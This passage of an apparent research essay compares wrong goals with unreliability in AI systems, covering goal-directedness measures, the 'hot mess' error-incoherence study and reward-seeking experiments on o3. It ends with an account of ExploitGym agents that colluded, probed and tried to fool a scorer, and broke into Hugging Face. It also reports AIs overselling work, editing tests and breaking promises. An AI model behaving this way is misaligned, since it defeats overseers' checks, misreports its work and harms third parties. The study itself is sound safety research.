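Capability failures can also be hard to notice. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger or more difficult tasks. The essay is based on its author's own experience with these systems. A user who receives such work may mistake the failure for a success, because the system was better at making the result look good than at doing the task.

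Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a system fails in 0.1% of trials, a tester who runs 100 trials has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A wrong goal might show up in the first trial where it leads to different behavior than the intended goal would, but somebody has to think of running that trial.

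### Wrong goals that spoil competence

The case for treating goal misgeneralization as the worse failure depends on the rest of the system working well. But a wrong goal often makes a system look foolish. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3 by first asking for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. The mistake was obvious and wasted only a little of the user's time.

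The tree-chopping agent did badly even at its own wrong goal, because it couldn't chop quickly once the trees were gone. If it had looked further ahead, it would have left some trees standing so it could chop more later, and the forest would have survived.

### Goals that give little reason to resist

Stories in which an AI deceives or overpowers people to keep its goal depend on the assumption that it wants the same outcome in every context and cares about that outcome beyond the current training episode. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that a system can be goal-directed in a useful sense without having a goal of this kind. It only needs parts that work towards some end and the ability to get around obstacles. A rat that learned to press a lever three steps away shows both if it walks six steps after someone moves the lever farther away. Similarly, an AI could plan carefully to get someone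 to a meeting next Thursday, and in another conversation plan just as carefully to answer a scientific question, without wanting the same outcome in both.

Even an AI with a lasting goal may have only a weak reason to seek power. Someone who wants money has some reason to rob a poorly guarded bank, but other considerations can easily outweigh it.

These points weaken the concern about AI systems resisting shutdown more than the concern about harm accumulating. Suppose a coding assistant aims in every task to make the tests pass rather than to make the program work, and never plans beyond the task at hand. It may never object to being switched off, but its faulty programs still accumulate.

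In his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith accepts that optimizing extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term outcomes would create a world of almost no value to people. But the usual arguments imply that even an AI with perfect long-term values would take over, because power would help it to realise them. He therefore wants safety to rest mainly on motives about actions instead of outcomes.

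An agent with this kind of motive checks whether what it is about to say is a lie and, if so, doesn't say it, even if honesty now will lead it to tell five lies later. An AI that followed instructions in the same way would shut down when told to, even though it could then follow no further instructions. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because in their model an agent values only the states it reaches. Like a habit, the motive doesn't depend on where the action leads. But it requires the agent to recognise what the action is, and a lie can take forms that no learned cue would match.

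Carlsmith expects motives about actions to tolerate small errors better than motives about outcomes. Recognising a cat takes a less accurate concept of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible, because a search for the extreme can find an image that fits the concept only where the concept is wrong. Similarly, a system with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still refuse to tell the lies that matter most.

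For example, when 100 units were divided between x and y, reserving 20 units for y kept the planner's loss to at most 0.45. If the designers get that limit slightly wrong and reserve only 19 units, the planner's maximum loss rises to 0.49, so a small error in the limit has a small effect.

The protection is weaker if the planner can satisfy the rule without satisfying its purpose, for example by counting spoiled units towards y's share. Carlsmith calls this the problem of the "nearest unblocked neighbor". An AI that still wants some long-term outcome may look for a harmful route that its rules don't forbid. An AI that won't lie, for instance, might find a way to take power without lying. The motive to follow the rules must also be strong enough that the AI won't override it when the stakes are high, but not so strong that the AI is too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith is more hopeful than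 many about this approach, but he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs turning down opportunities for power when they are smarter than humans and have strange motives.

### When each failure is worse

A slightly wrong goal is likely to do more harm than a capability failure when a system makes a great many decisions and the harm from them adds up. The damage is greatest if the goal omits something that the system depletes by pursuing it, and if the people in charge see only measures that improve along with the goal. A recommendation system that gradually drives out everything its goal omits does this kind of harm even if it never resists correction. Resistance makes the harm worse, but it occurs only if the system pursues an outcome, predicts that correction would prevent that outcome, has a way to interfere, and has no stronger goal that weighs against interfering.

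Capability failures are likely to do more harm when a single wrong step can't be undone and nobody has time to intervene, or when many copies share a weakness and people depend on all of them at once. If the goal only gets the balance between its parts wrong, as with the weight of 0.9 that left a perfect planner 0.003 worse off, even a modest risk of accidents will outweigh that error.

Improving a system's reliability can change which failure does more harm. Suppose again that a wrong goal does 0.1 units of harm per step, and that a disaster would do 1,000. At a 0.1% risk of disaster per step, accidents do an average of 1 unit of harm per step, ten times as much as the wrong goal. If engineers reduce the risk to 0.01%, the two failures do equal harm on average. Below that, the wrong goal does more harm, and further gains in reliability do not reduce that harm.

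## Measuring whether failures are consistent or erratic

Whether a wrong goal or unreliability does more harm depends partly on how much of the system's error is consistent. Researchers have tried to measure this in two ways. One is to compare how well a goal predicts the system's behavior with how well a fixed rule does. The other is to give the system the same task many times and check whether it keeps failing in the same way.

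### Comparing a goal with a rule

Dennett proposed predicting a system from its aims when that works better than predicting it from its mechanism. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this idea into a calculation. It describes an *agent* by its goal and a *device* by a rule that links its observations to its actions. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws explain why its path is a parabola and a goal of reaching the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "keep the room near 20 degrees" and "heat when it is below 20 degrees" are about equally simple. One network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is natural to describe as an agent even though it plays without looking ahead, because "it wants to win at Go" is much shorter than a description of its mechanism.

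Langosco and colleagues used this method to make their definition of goal misgeneralization precise. Let τ be a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did. Its probability under each description is

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R, and

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules d.

The weights η express how plausible each goal or rule was beforehand. If agents and devices were equally likely to begin with, then

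P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / [p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ)].

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward in the new situation and p_agt is greater than p_dev on average, which indicates that it is still pursuing some goal.

Suppose a system passes 20 junctions that look alike, each with four exits. It always takes the exit on the shortest route to one of 400 possible goals, and no other goal fits. Averaging over every possible rate of mistakes, to allow for imperfect agents, gives the path a probability of 1/21 under that goal. Multiplying by the goal's weight of 1/400 gives 1/8,400. A rule that doesn't distinguish between the junctions can only assign fixed probabilities to the four exits. If the shortest route always uses the same exit, the average over all such rules is 1/1,771, and the system has a 17% chance of being an agent. If the route uses each exit five times, the average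 falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the odds that the system is an agent exceed two billion to one. A goal predicts behavior much better than a rule when it calls for different actions in situations that the rule treats as the same.

### Four kinds of path through a grid

Langosco and colleagues tried the method on a 20-by-20 grid. They scripted the paths to imitate different kinds of policy, so the results don't come from trained agents. In the table, a lower figure means a better prediction.

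| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved (goal misgeneralization) | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Moves at random unless it meets a memorised route (capability failure) | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goes to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

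The misgeneralizing path looks as much like an agent's as the successful paths do, while the path from the capability failure looks less like one. The researchers wanted the test to show this difference.

The capability failure was an easy case, though, because the system moved at random for up to 50 steps. A random path of 50 steps in four directions has a −log probability of 50 × ln 4, or 69.3. The device description therefore predicted the path about as well as guessing, and the agent description did slightly worse. The figure of 0.0674 doesn't mean the researchers had found a rule behind the behaviour.

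A consistent habit would be harder to classify. A table that stores, for every square, the next step towards the goal's old position would follow exactly the same path as the misgeneralizing policy and also get 0.9999. The devices in this test respond only to the kind of square in front of them, so none of them can represent such a table. A high score shows that a goal predicts the behaviour better than the devices tested, but the right device may not be among them.

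### Why the test does not scale

Calculating p_agt requires a list of possible goals and the best action for each goal in every state. This is feasible when the goals are squares on a small grid. But an agent that writes software could have goals that nobody would think to list, and finding the best way to pursue even one might be harder than the agent's own task. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights for the goals are generally hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable. They add that systems made of several agents don't fit naturally into either category.

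The choice of weights can also decide whether a system counts as an agent or a device. One could give less weight to descriptions that need longer programs. But a device's program may itself contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues also consider penalising slow programs, which creates the opposite problem: if the time agents spend planning isn't penalised, everything may look like an agent. They suggest handicapping agents to compensate, and they accept that the result depends on the observer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, arguing that any measurement of agency is relative to a frame of reference.

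*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method that doesn't require a list of rules. The method starts with a possible goal and considers policies that achieve it to varying degrees but are otherwise as random as possible. It then finds the policy that best predicts the system's behaviour and measures how much better that policy predicts it than a uniform guess does. If a mouse chooses between left and right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores the full 0.69, as does one that always goes towards it, because both behaviours are equally unlikely to be accidental. The researchers think neural networks might let the method scale up, but their experiments were small. Because the method compares the system with random behaviour, a high score could also reflect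 a habit rather than pursuit of the goal.

### Giving a model the same task many times

Hägele and colleagues take an approach that works on large language models because it requires no list of goals or rules. It needs only a task with a known correct result. They run one model on the task repeatedly and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one, and *variance* is how much individual results differ from that average. For a set of questions q, they define

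error-incoherence = Σ variance(q) / Σ error(q).

A value of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, and 1 means its errors have no consistent direction. Statisticians usually estimate bias and variance by retraining a model several times. Here the model stays fixed, and its answers vary because their words are chosen randomly and, on the multiple-choice benchmarks, because the worked examples in the prompt change.

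The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions from the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks, respectively, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model would accept being disconnected. Models also acted as coding agents on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. They collected at least 30 samples per question, which was enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions but not necessarily for a single question.

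### What the measure does on a single test

SWE-bench checks an agent's code with *unit tests*, each of which the code either passes or fails. Suppose a model's code passes a particular test with probability p. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, so that the correct result is 1 and the model's average is p. Then:

1. The model fails with probability 1 − p, and each failure has a squared error of 1, so the error is 1 − p.
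2. The average falls short of the correct result by 1 − p, so bias² is (1 − p)².
3. The remainder is the variance, (1 − p) − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p.

| Chance of passing (p) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

On a single test, a better model always scores as more incoherent. The first and last models have the same variance, but the last has much less bias, so variance makes up a larger share of its error.

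This simple relationship disappears when researchers pool many tests. With equal weight for each test, the measure becomes

Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / Σ (1 − pⱼ).

This is the chance that a randomly chosen failure would be followed by a success if the model were run again on the same test. Three imaginary models, each given 100 tests, show how it can rise or fall.

| Chance of passing the first 50 tests | Chance of passing the other 50 | Average failures | Error-incoherence |
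|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 55 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 40 | 0.38 |

The second and third models are both better than the first. The second always passes the tests that the first nearly always passed, so it fails only tests it can never pass, and retrying would not help. The third sometimes passes tests that the first always failed, and many of its failures would go away on a second attempt. An improvement can therefore raise or lower error-incoherence, depending on which tests the model gets better at.

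A test that records only passes and failures also can't show whether two failures were alike. An agent that never passes has an error-incoherence of 0, even if it writes different nonsense on every attempt. Multiple-choice questions give a little more information. If the researchers measure squared error, a model that always makes the same wrong choice when it errs again has an error-incoherence of p, its success rate, while one that spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options has 1/3 + 2p/3.

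The two methods therefore classify failures differently.

| System | Agents-and-devices test | Error-incoherence on a pass-or-fail test |
|---|---|---|
| Competently pursues a wrong goal and always fails | Agent | 0 |
| Repeats an outdated habit and always fails | Device, if the listed rules include the habit | 0 |
| Acts at random and always fails | Probably a device, but neither description fits well | 0 |
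| Pursues the right goal and fails 1% of the time | Agent | 0.99 |

Low error-incoherence alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has a wrong goal. High error-incoherence is better evidence that it doesn't, because it means the model often gets the same task right.

### Longer reasoning, larger models and averaging

The clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning, or with the number of actions it took, across all tasks and frontier models. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one. By contrast, telling models to reason for longer made most of them slightly less incoherent, perhaps because they had more opportunity to catch mistakes.

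The arithmetic of a single test can't explain the rise, because harder tests have a lower p and would score lower. But the comparison within questions doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic. The same pattern would appear if, on some questions, a short argument can plausibly support only one answer while long arguments can support several.

Model size had no consistent effect on error-incoherence. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models followed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not show the rise on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

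For a more controlled test, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where b is the lowest point and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned from 20,000 recorded descents. Each then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the networks learned the correct objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

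That conclusion has two weaknesses. First, the networks always chose the most likely next digit, so they would have repeated any descent exactly from the same starting point. The variance came from differences between starting points, and a network that reliably went wrong in a different direction from each starting point would have counted as erratic. Second, the recorded descents all led to the correct lowest point. They included no proxy like the right-hand wall in CoinRun, so the experiment couldn't show whether a network would have learned one.

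In theory, averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. The researchers confirmed this with 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaged in groups of up to 32. For example, if bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, a single answer has an error of 0.4 and an error-incoherence of 0.75. Averaging ten answers lowers the error to 0.13 and the error-incoherence to 0.23. Averaging more answers makes the remaining error more consistent but can't reduce it below 0.1.

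### The "hot mess" dispute

The paper takes its title from a 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of its authors. He proposed that more intelligent entities tend to be more of a "hot mess" whose actions undermine one another, whereas many accounts of AI risk suppose that a more intelligent AI will pursue its goal more single-mindedly. He tested the idea with a small survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, living things, well-known humans and institutions. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

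The survey measured opinions, and its raters disagreed widely about coherence. Its question also combined several ideas, including whether an entity pursues a single fixed goal and whether it undermines itself. Someone with many unrelated interests might score badly on the first but rarely undermine themselves. A thermostat has a simpler aim than Google, but we can infer little from that about which is more effective.

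*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique from February 2026, objects that error-incoherence is a share and so doesn't measure the absolute size of the bias. A model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million could be extremely capable and still have an error-incoherence close to 1, while a broken model that always gives the same answer scores 0. The critique also calls the effect of size mixed at best, and argues that the optimizer experiment provides almost no evidence about dangerous AI, because the small networks missed the target through lack of ability. The measure also wouldn't detect a system that hid a wrong goal by answering test questions correctly, since any errors it made on those questions would be ordinary slips.

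In the discussion below the critique, a member of the research team agreed with some of these points, said that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. Making similar errors across runs is different from making few errors, and from making similar errors throughout a single run. An agent that picked a different wrong goal in each run and pursued it competently to the end would look erratic by this measure but could do serious harm every time.

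The revised paper by Hägele and colleagues uses the term "error-incoherence", but the abstract on the ICLR 2026 website still uses "incoherence". In their revised blog post, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent. They still regard their results as some evidence that future failures may look more like industrial accidents.

One reader defended this inference. Many arguments about AI risk assume that skills carry over to new situations better than goals do. If so, a capable system with a wrong goal should fail consistently, because it knows which action best serves that goal. An exception would be a system that picked a new goal at random each time, but if it did this from one day to the next, it would keep undoing its own work. Frequent inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence against that assumption. Another reader replied that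 the best action is sometimes to randomise. A perfect player of rock-paper-scissors moves unpredictably, and its variance would count as incoherence.

The defence seems right about which way the evidence points, but the evidence is weak. An inconsistent answer to a science question makes it less likely that the model was pursuing a wrong goal when it answered. We can infer little from it about what the same model would do when a proxy goal and the intended one require different actions.

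### Later measurements

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole study by Hägele and colleagues on newer models, but several papers from 2026 have measured how consistently AI agents behave. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models. On tasks where a model used at most two different sequences of actions, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% where it used four or more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the most accurate and the most consistent. This doesn't contradict the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because the 2026 paper measured the consistency of all behaviour, including successes, and a model that rarely fails can be expected to vary less.

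*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) sorts tasks by whether a model succeeds always, sometimes, or never. It attributes the mixed results to random choices that occasionally lead a capable model away from a workable approach. On tasks the model always fails, it consistently takes a wrong path. The paper interprets this as a lack of ability, but a model pursuing a wrong goal could also fail every time.

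Most failures can also be consistent. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), agents attempted the same data-processing tasks three times with each of several models. Most of the remaining failures recurred every time, so the paper recommends redesigning the system rather than trying to reduce its randomness. But three runs are too few to be sure that a failure is consistent, because a model with a 10% chance of success on a task has a 73% chance of failing it three times in a row.

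Some differences between runs may also come from an agent's surroundings, such as a website that has changed. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 19 tasks with simulated tools that always respond the same way, so any variation must come from the model.

### When the target is wrong

All these measurements depend on what counts as correct. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what its designers intended. They believe the second gap was negligible in their tasks. Where it isn't, they worry that it would come to dominate the error, because greater capability shrinks the first gap and the variance but leaves the second gap unchanged.

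Suppose a model's behaviour has a bias of 0.2 relative to the training objective and a variance of 0.3. The objective itself is off by 0.1 in the same direction. A stronger model has a bias of 0.02 relative to the objective and a variance of 0.003.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error measured against the training objective | 0.34 | 0.0034 |
| Error-incoherence measured against the training objective | 0.88 | 0.88 |
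| Error measured against the intended goal | 0.39 | 0.0174 |
| Error-incoherence measured against the intended goal | 0.77 | 0.17 |

A developer who checked the stronger model only against its training objective would find that 88% of its small remaining error was random. If the developer instead checked the model against what the designers wanted, the error would be five times as large, and 83% of it would be consistent.

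## Evidence from language-model agents

Developers train language-model agents partly by reinforcement learning on tasks such as writing software. A *grader*, which may be a set of unit tests or another AI model, scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. "Score well" would be a natural proxy goal for such an agent to learn, because it is simple and useful in every training environment. It differs from the intended goal when the grader makes mistakes or nobody is grading.

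It is easier to show that agents cheat than to show that they have a slightly wrong goal, such as a high score. An agent might edit a failing test out of habit because it has learned that trick, because a user told it to get the test to pass at any cost, or because it worked out that the edit would raise its score. The third case is the only one in which we should expect the agent to look for a new trick when the old one stops working.

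### How training could teach it

"Run right" worked in CoinRun because of how that game was built. An agent that trains on many unrelated tasks gains little from a shortcut like this, which works in only a few of them, but finding out what the grader checks helps in almost all of them.

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris (2025) generalise this reasoning in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. They treat a network as a collection of patterns that each push it towards certain actions. If picking up rubbish earns a reward, training strengthens the patterns that made the network pick it up. A pattern counts as a motivation if it favours actions it predicts will lead to a particular result. A motivation to get reward favours actions it predicts the grader will reward, so training keeps strengthening it as long as those predictions are accurate.

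Motivations other than reward-seeking could produce the same behaviour. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a family of such motivations and gives reward-seeking no special place among them. Which one a model learns matters because, according to *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different results in deployment. The same follow-up concedes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motives.

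Training can even spread a trait that does nothing to earn reward. Biologists track such changes with the Price equation. In its simplest form, if each attempt influences the next version of the model in proportion to its reward r, the share z̄ of attempts that show a trait changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(r, z) / r̄,

where z is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, and r̄ is the average reward. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts begin with speculation about the grader. Those attempts score 0.7 on average and the others 0.5, so r̄ is 0.54. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.032, and dividing by 0.54 gives a rise of about 0.06, which takes the share to 26% after one round. The sum is the same whether the speculation causes the higher scores or merely accompanies them.

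*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this on a small artificial policy. The reward depended only on each action's quality, but the researchers also gave the actions a trait that correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative, and the equation closely matched both changes. A trait cannot spread if it appears in none of the policy's attempts.

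Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The method is meant to help developers find and address the pressures that favor misaligned traits.

Training variety may be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge, and a rough calculation shows why. Suppose training has 1,000 updates, each of which multiplies the strength of any strategy that helped by 1.01. With a single environment, a local trick and a general strategy both grow about 21,000-fold, so whichever started out stronger stays ahead. With 50 environments, each environment's local trick gets only 20 updates and grows by 22%, while the general strategy still gets all 1,000, so it could overtake the tricks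 even if it started out a thousand times weaker.

The calculation assumes that practice in one environment strengthens the general strategy in all the others, which may not be true of a real network. The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more careful and gives a similar result. In it, enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. In the discussion of that post, one reader objected that arithmetic also carries over between environments and has nothing to do with reward-seeking. Varied training should favour general skills of every kind, and we can't tell from the theory alone how much of what a model learns will be about its grader.

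### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that wants the grader's approval and a model that wants what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader rewards the right things. Researchers separated the mouse's two possible goals by moving the cheese. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) takes a similar approach with language models, changing what they believe about the grader.

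The researchers trained the models further on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented the grader's preferences as established fact. They did not state the preferences in the prompt because capable models often respond as if such a statement were a test. The documents described the preferences but never showed an AI acting on them, so the models had no behaviour to copy.

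A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumes that users like it too. To rule this out, the researchers set the grader against somebody else. They made two copies of each model. One learned that the grader prefers style A and users prefer style B, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

gap = (rate of A when the grader prefers A) − (rate of A when users prefer A).

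A positive gap means that the model favours the grader. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. To check the method, they first trained three models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly matched each model to the party it was trained to please. On three other tests, it failed to show that the user-pleasing model preferred users to the grader, perhaps because the original model already favoured the grader.

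They then applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early versions to the late ones, whichever party the grader was in conflict with. The gap changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two of the other parties, so the later versions had not simply become more responsive to any authority they read about. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two.

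In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
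|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking its promises at a rate close to this 87% before it learned anything from the documents, and it largely stopped when it came to believe that the grader would reward honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same widening difference between the early and late versions.

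This is the best evidence so far of a goal that carries over to new situations. It has the same logic as the experiments in which rats learned to dislike the food they had been pressing a lever for. The researchers changed what the model believed about the results of an action, then watched what it did while giving it no reward. A fixed habit would not have changed, and the model was not obeying an instruction, since nobody had told it to please the grader and the documents gave it an equally explicit reason to please somebody else.

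Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that had learned to cheat by altering the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one of the coding styles, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points for one model, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. For the other model, the gap was 15 points with the training and 2 without it. The documents never mentioned altering tests, so at least the first model seems to have learned something broader than that trick.

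The same paper describes Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments it can exploit differently from those it can't, and that the difference grows over training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

It is unclear how widely the o3 result applies, since it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it by comparing versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that the method takes a lot of adjustment to work, so a null result may mean that the model never adopted the new belief. But if the effect is really absent in Olmo, reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking,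 and a lab could look for what Olmo's training did differently.

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use one specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but some stuck on impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. Over the next few days, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

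Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

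The transcripts suggest that most agents had a motive other than stealing solutions to the benchmark. News site The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* had reported theft as the motive, based on OpenAI's first account. METR used AI to label the reasons expressed by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, and an agent could have several reasons.

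| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to get information about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to get solutions or earlier attempts. The agents had little need for solutions, because within hours of finding one another they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the flaw. But they had also read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that a model would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in the wrong way. So they set out to learn how the scorer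 worked and how to fool it.

The agents had already worked out the flags and could have earned full marks by submitting them. Instead, they attacked another company's systems to defeat a safeguard that they assumed existed but that OpenAI's version of the benchmark did not have.

Much of their work was well organised. One agent with a large budget divided the problem into several lines of research and, over the periods when it was active, issued about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Agents agreed on rules for who could change a shared file and who could veto a change. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. They also ran experiments that no agent could have managed alone. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so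 it can't observe how the scorer handles that answer. Several agents therefore left behind scripts that would report to the others when the scorer started, and one of these scripts revealed part of the command that ran the scorer.

The agents were also often confused. Some hoped, for reasons METR couldn't determine, that Hugging Face hosted the programs they were meant to attack. Others claimed to see a pattern in when their machines reset, but the next resets didn't follow it. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived. Several destroyed their own runs while testing ways to falsify their records. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help and only hoped to find something useful there.

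The goal of scoring well would explain much of this behavior, including why agents with impossible tasks kept looking for new means, why nearly all of them wanted the same information, and why they took so much trouble over a check they believed existed. Their confusion doesn't count against this explanation, because an agent can have a goal and still understand the world poorly. If anything, their mistaken belief about the scorer helps show what they were after, as the invented documents did for o3. Their methods varied so much that a measure of consistency across runs, like the one Hägele and colleagues used, might have rated them as erratic.

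Some of the behaviour doesn't fit agents that care only about their own scores. Agents volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others might pass. Most of the volunteers had little to lose, because they were nearly out of budget or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, but they also had nothing to gain for their own scores. Other agents did protect their own chances. The agent that first suggested leaving a script for the scorer removed its own script minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

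Some agents raised ethical concerns, but these rarely stopped them. One asked the others about emailing a dataset's owner to request access, and dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One of them reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

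The agents' instructions told them to retrieve the flag and restricted them to one way of doing it. They kept pursuing the flag while looking for ways around the restriction, so the attack was not obedience to the people who set the task. A quarter of the 100 agents did cite an assignment from another agent, which is a kind of instruction. The agents may have helped one another out of habit, because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain settings. Their search for a way past the scorer is harder to explain as a habit, because they tried so many approaches that were new to them. It looks like they carried a goal into a new situation, though each agent may have had that goal only for the length of its task.

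METR's evidence has weaknesses. The transcripts were too long for the investigators to read, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to label them, and had no time to check the labels in detail. They examined only agents that had used the message board, which were a small and probably unrepresentative share of those OpenAI launched. Their remit did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

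Even so, the agents' competence made the harm possible. They were skilled enough at finding new ways to pursue their goal that they got out of a flawed test and into the systems of an unrelated company.

### Runs that fall apart

Agents also fail in ways that serve no goal. In Vending-Bench, a simulation built by Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine. It has to order stock, set prices and pay a daily fee. These tasks are easy on any given day, but a run lasts more than 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Backlund and Petersson (2025) found that results varied greatly from run to run, and that every model they tested behaved erratically in some runs.

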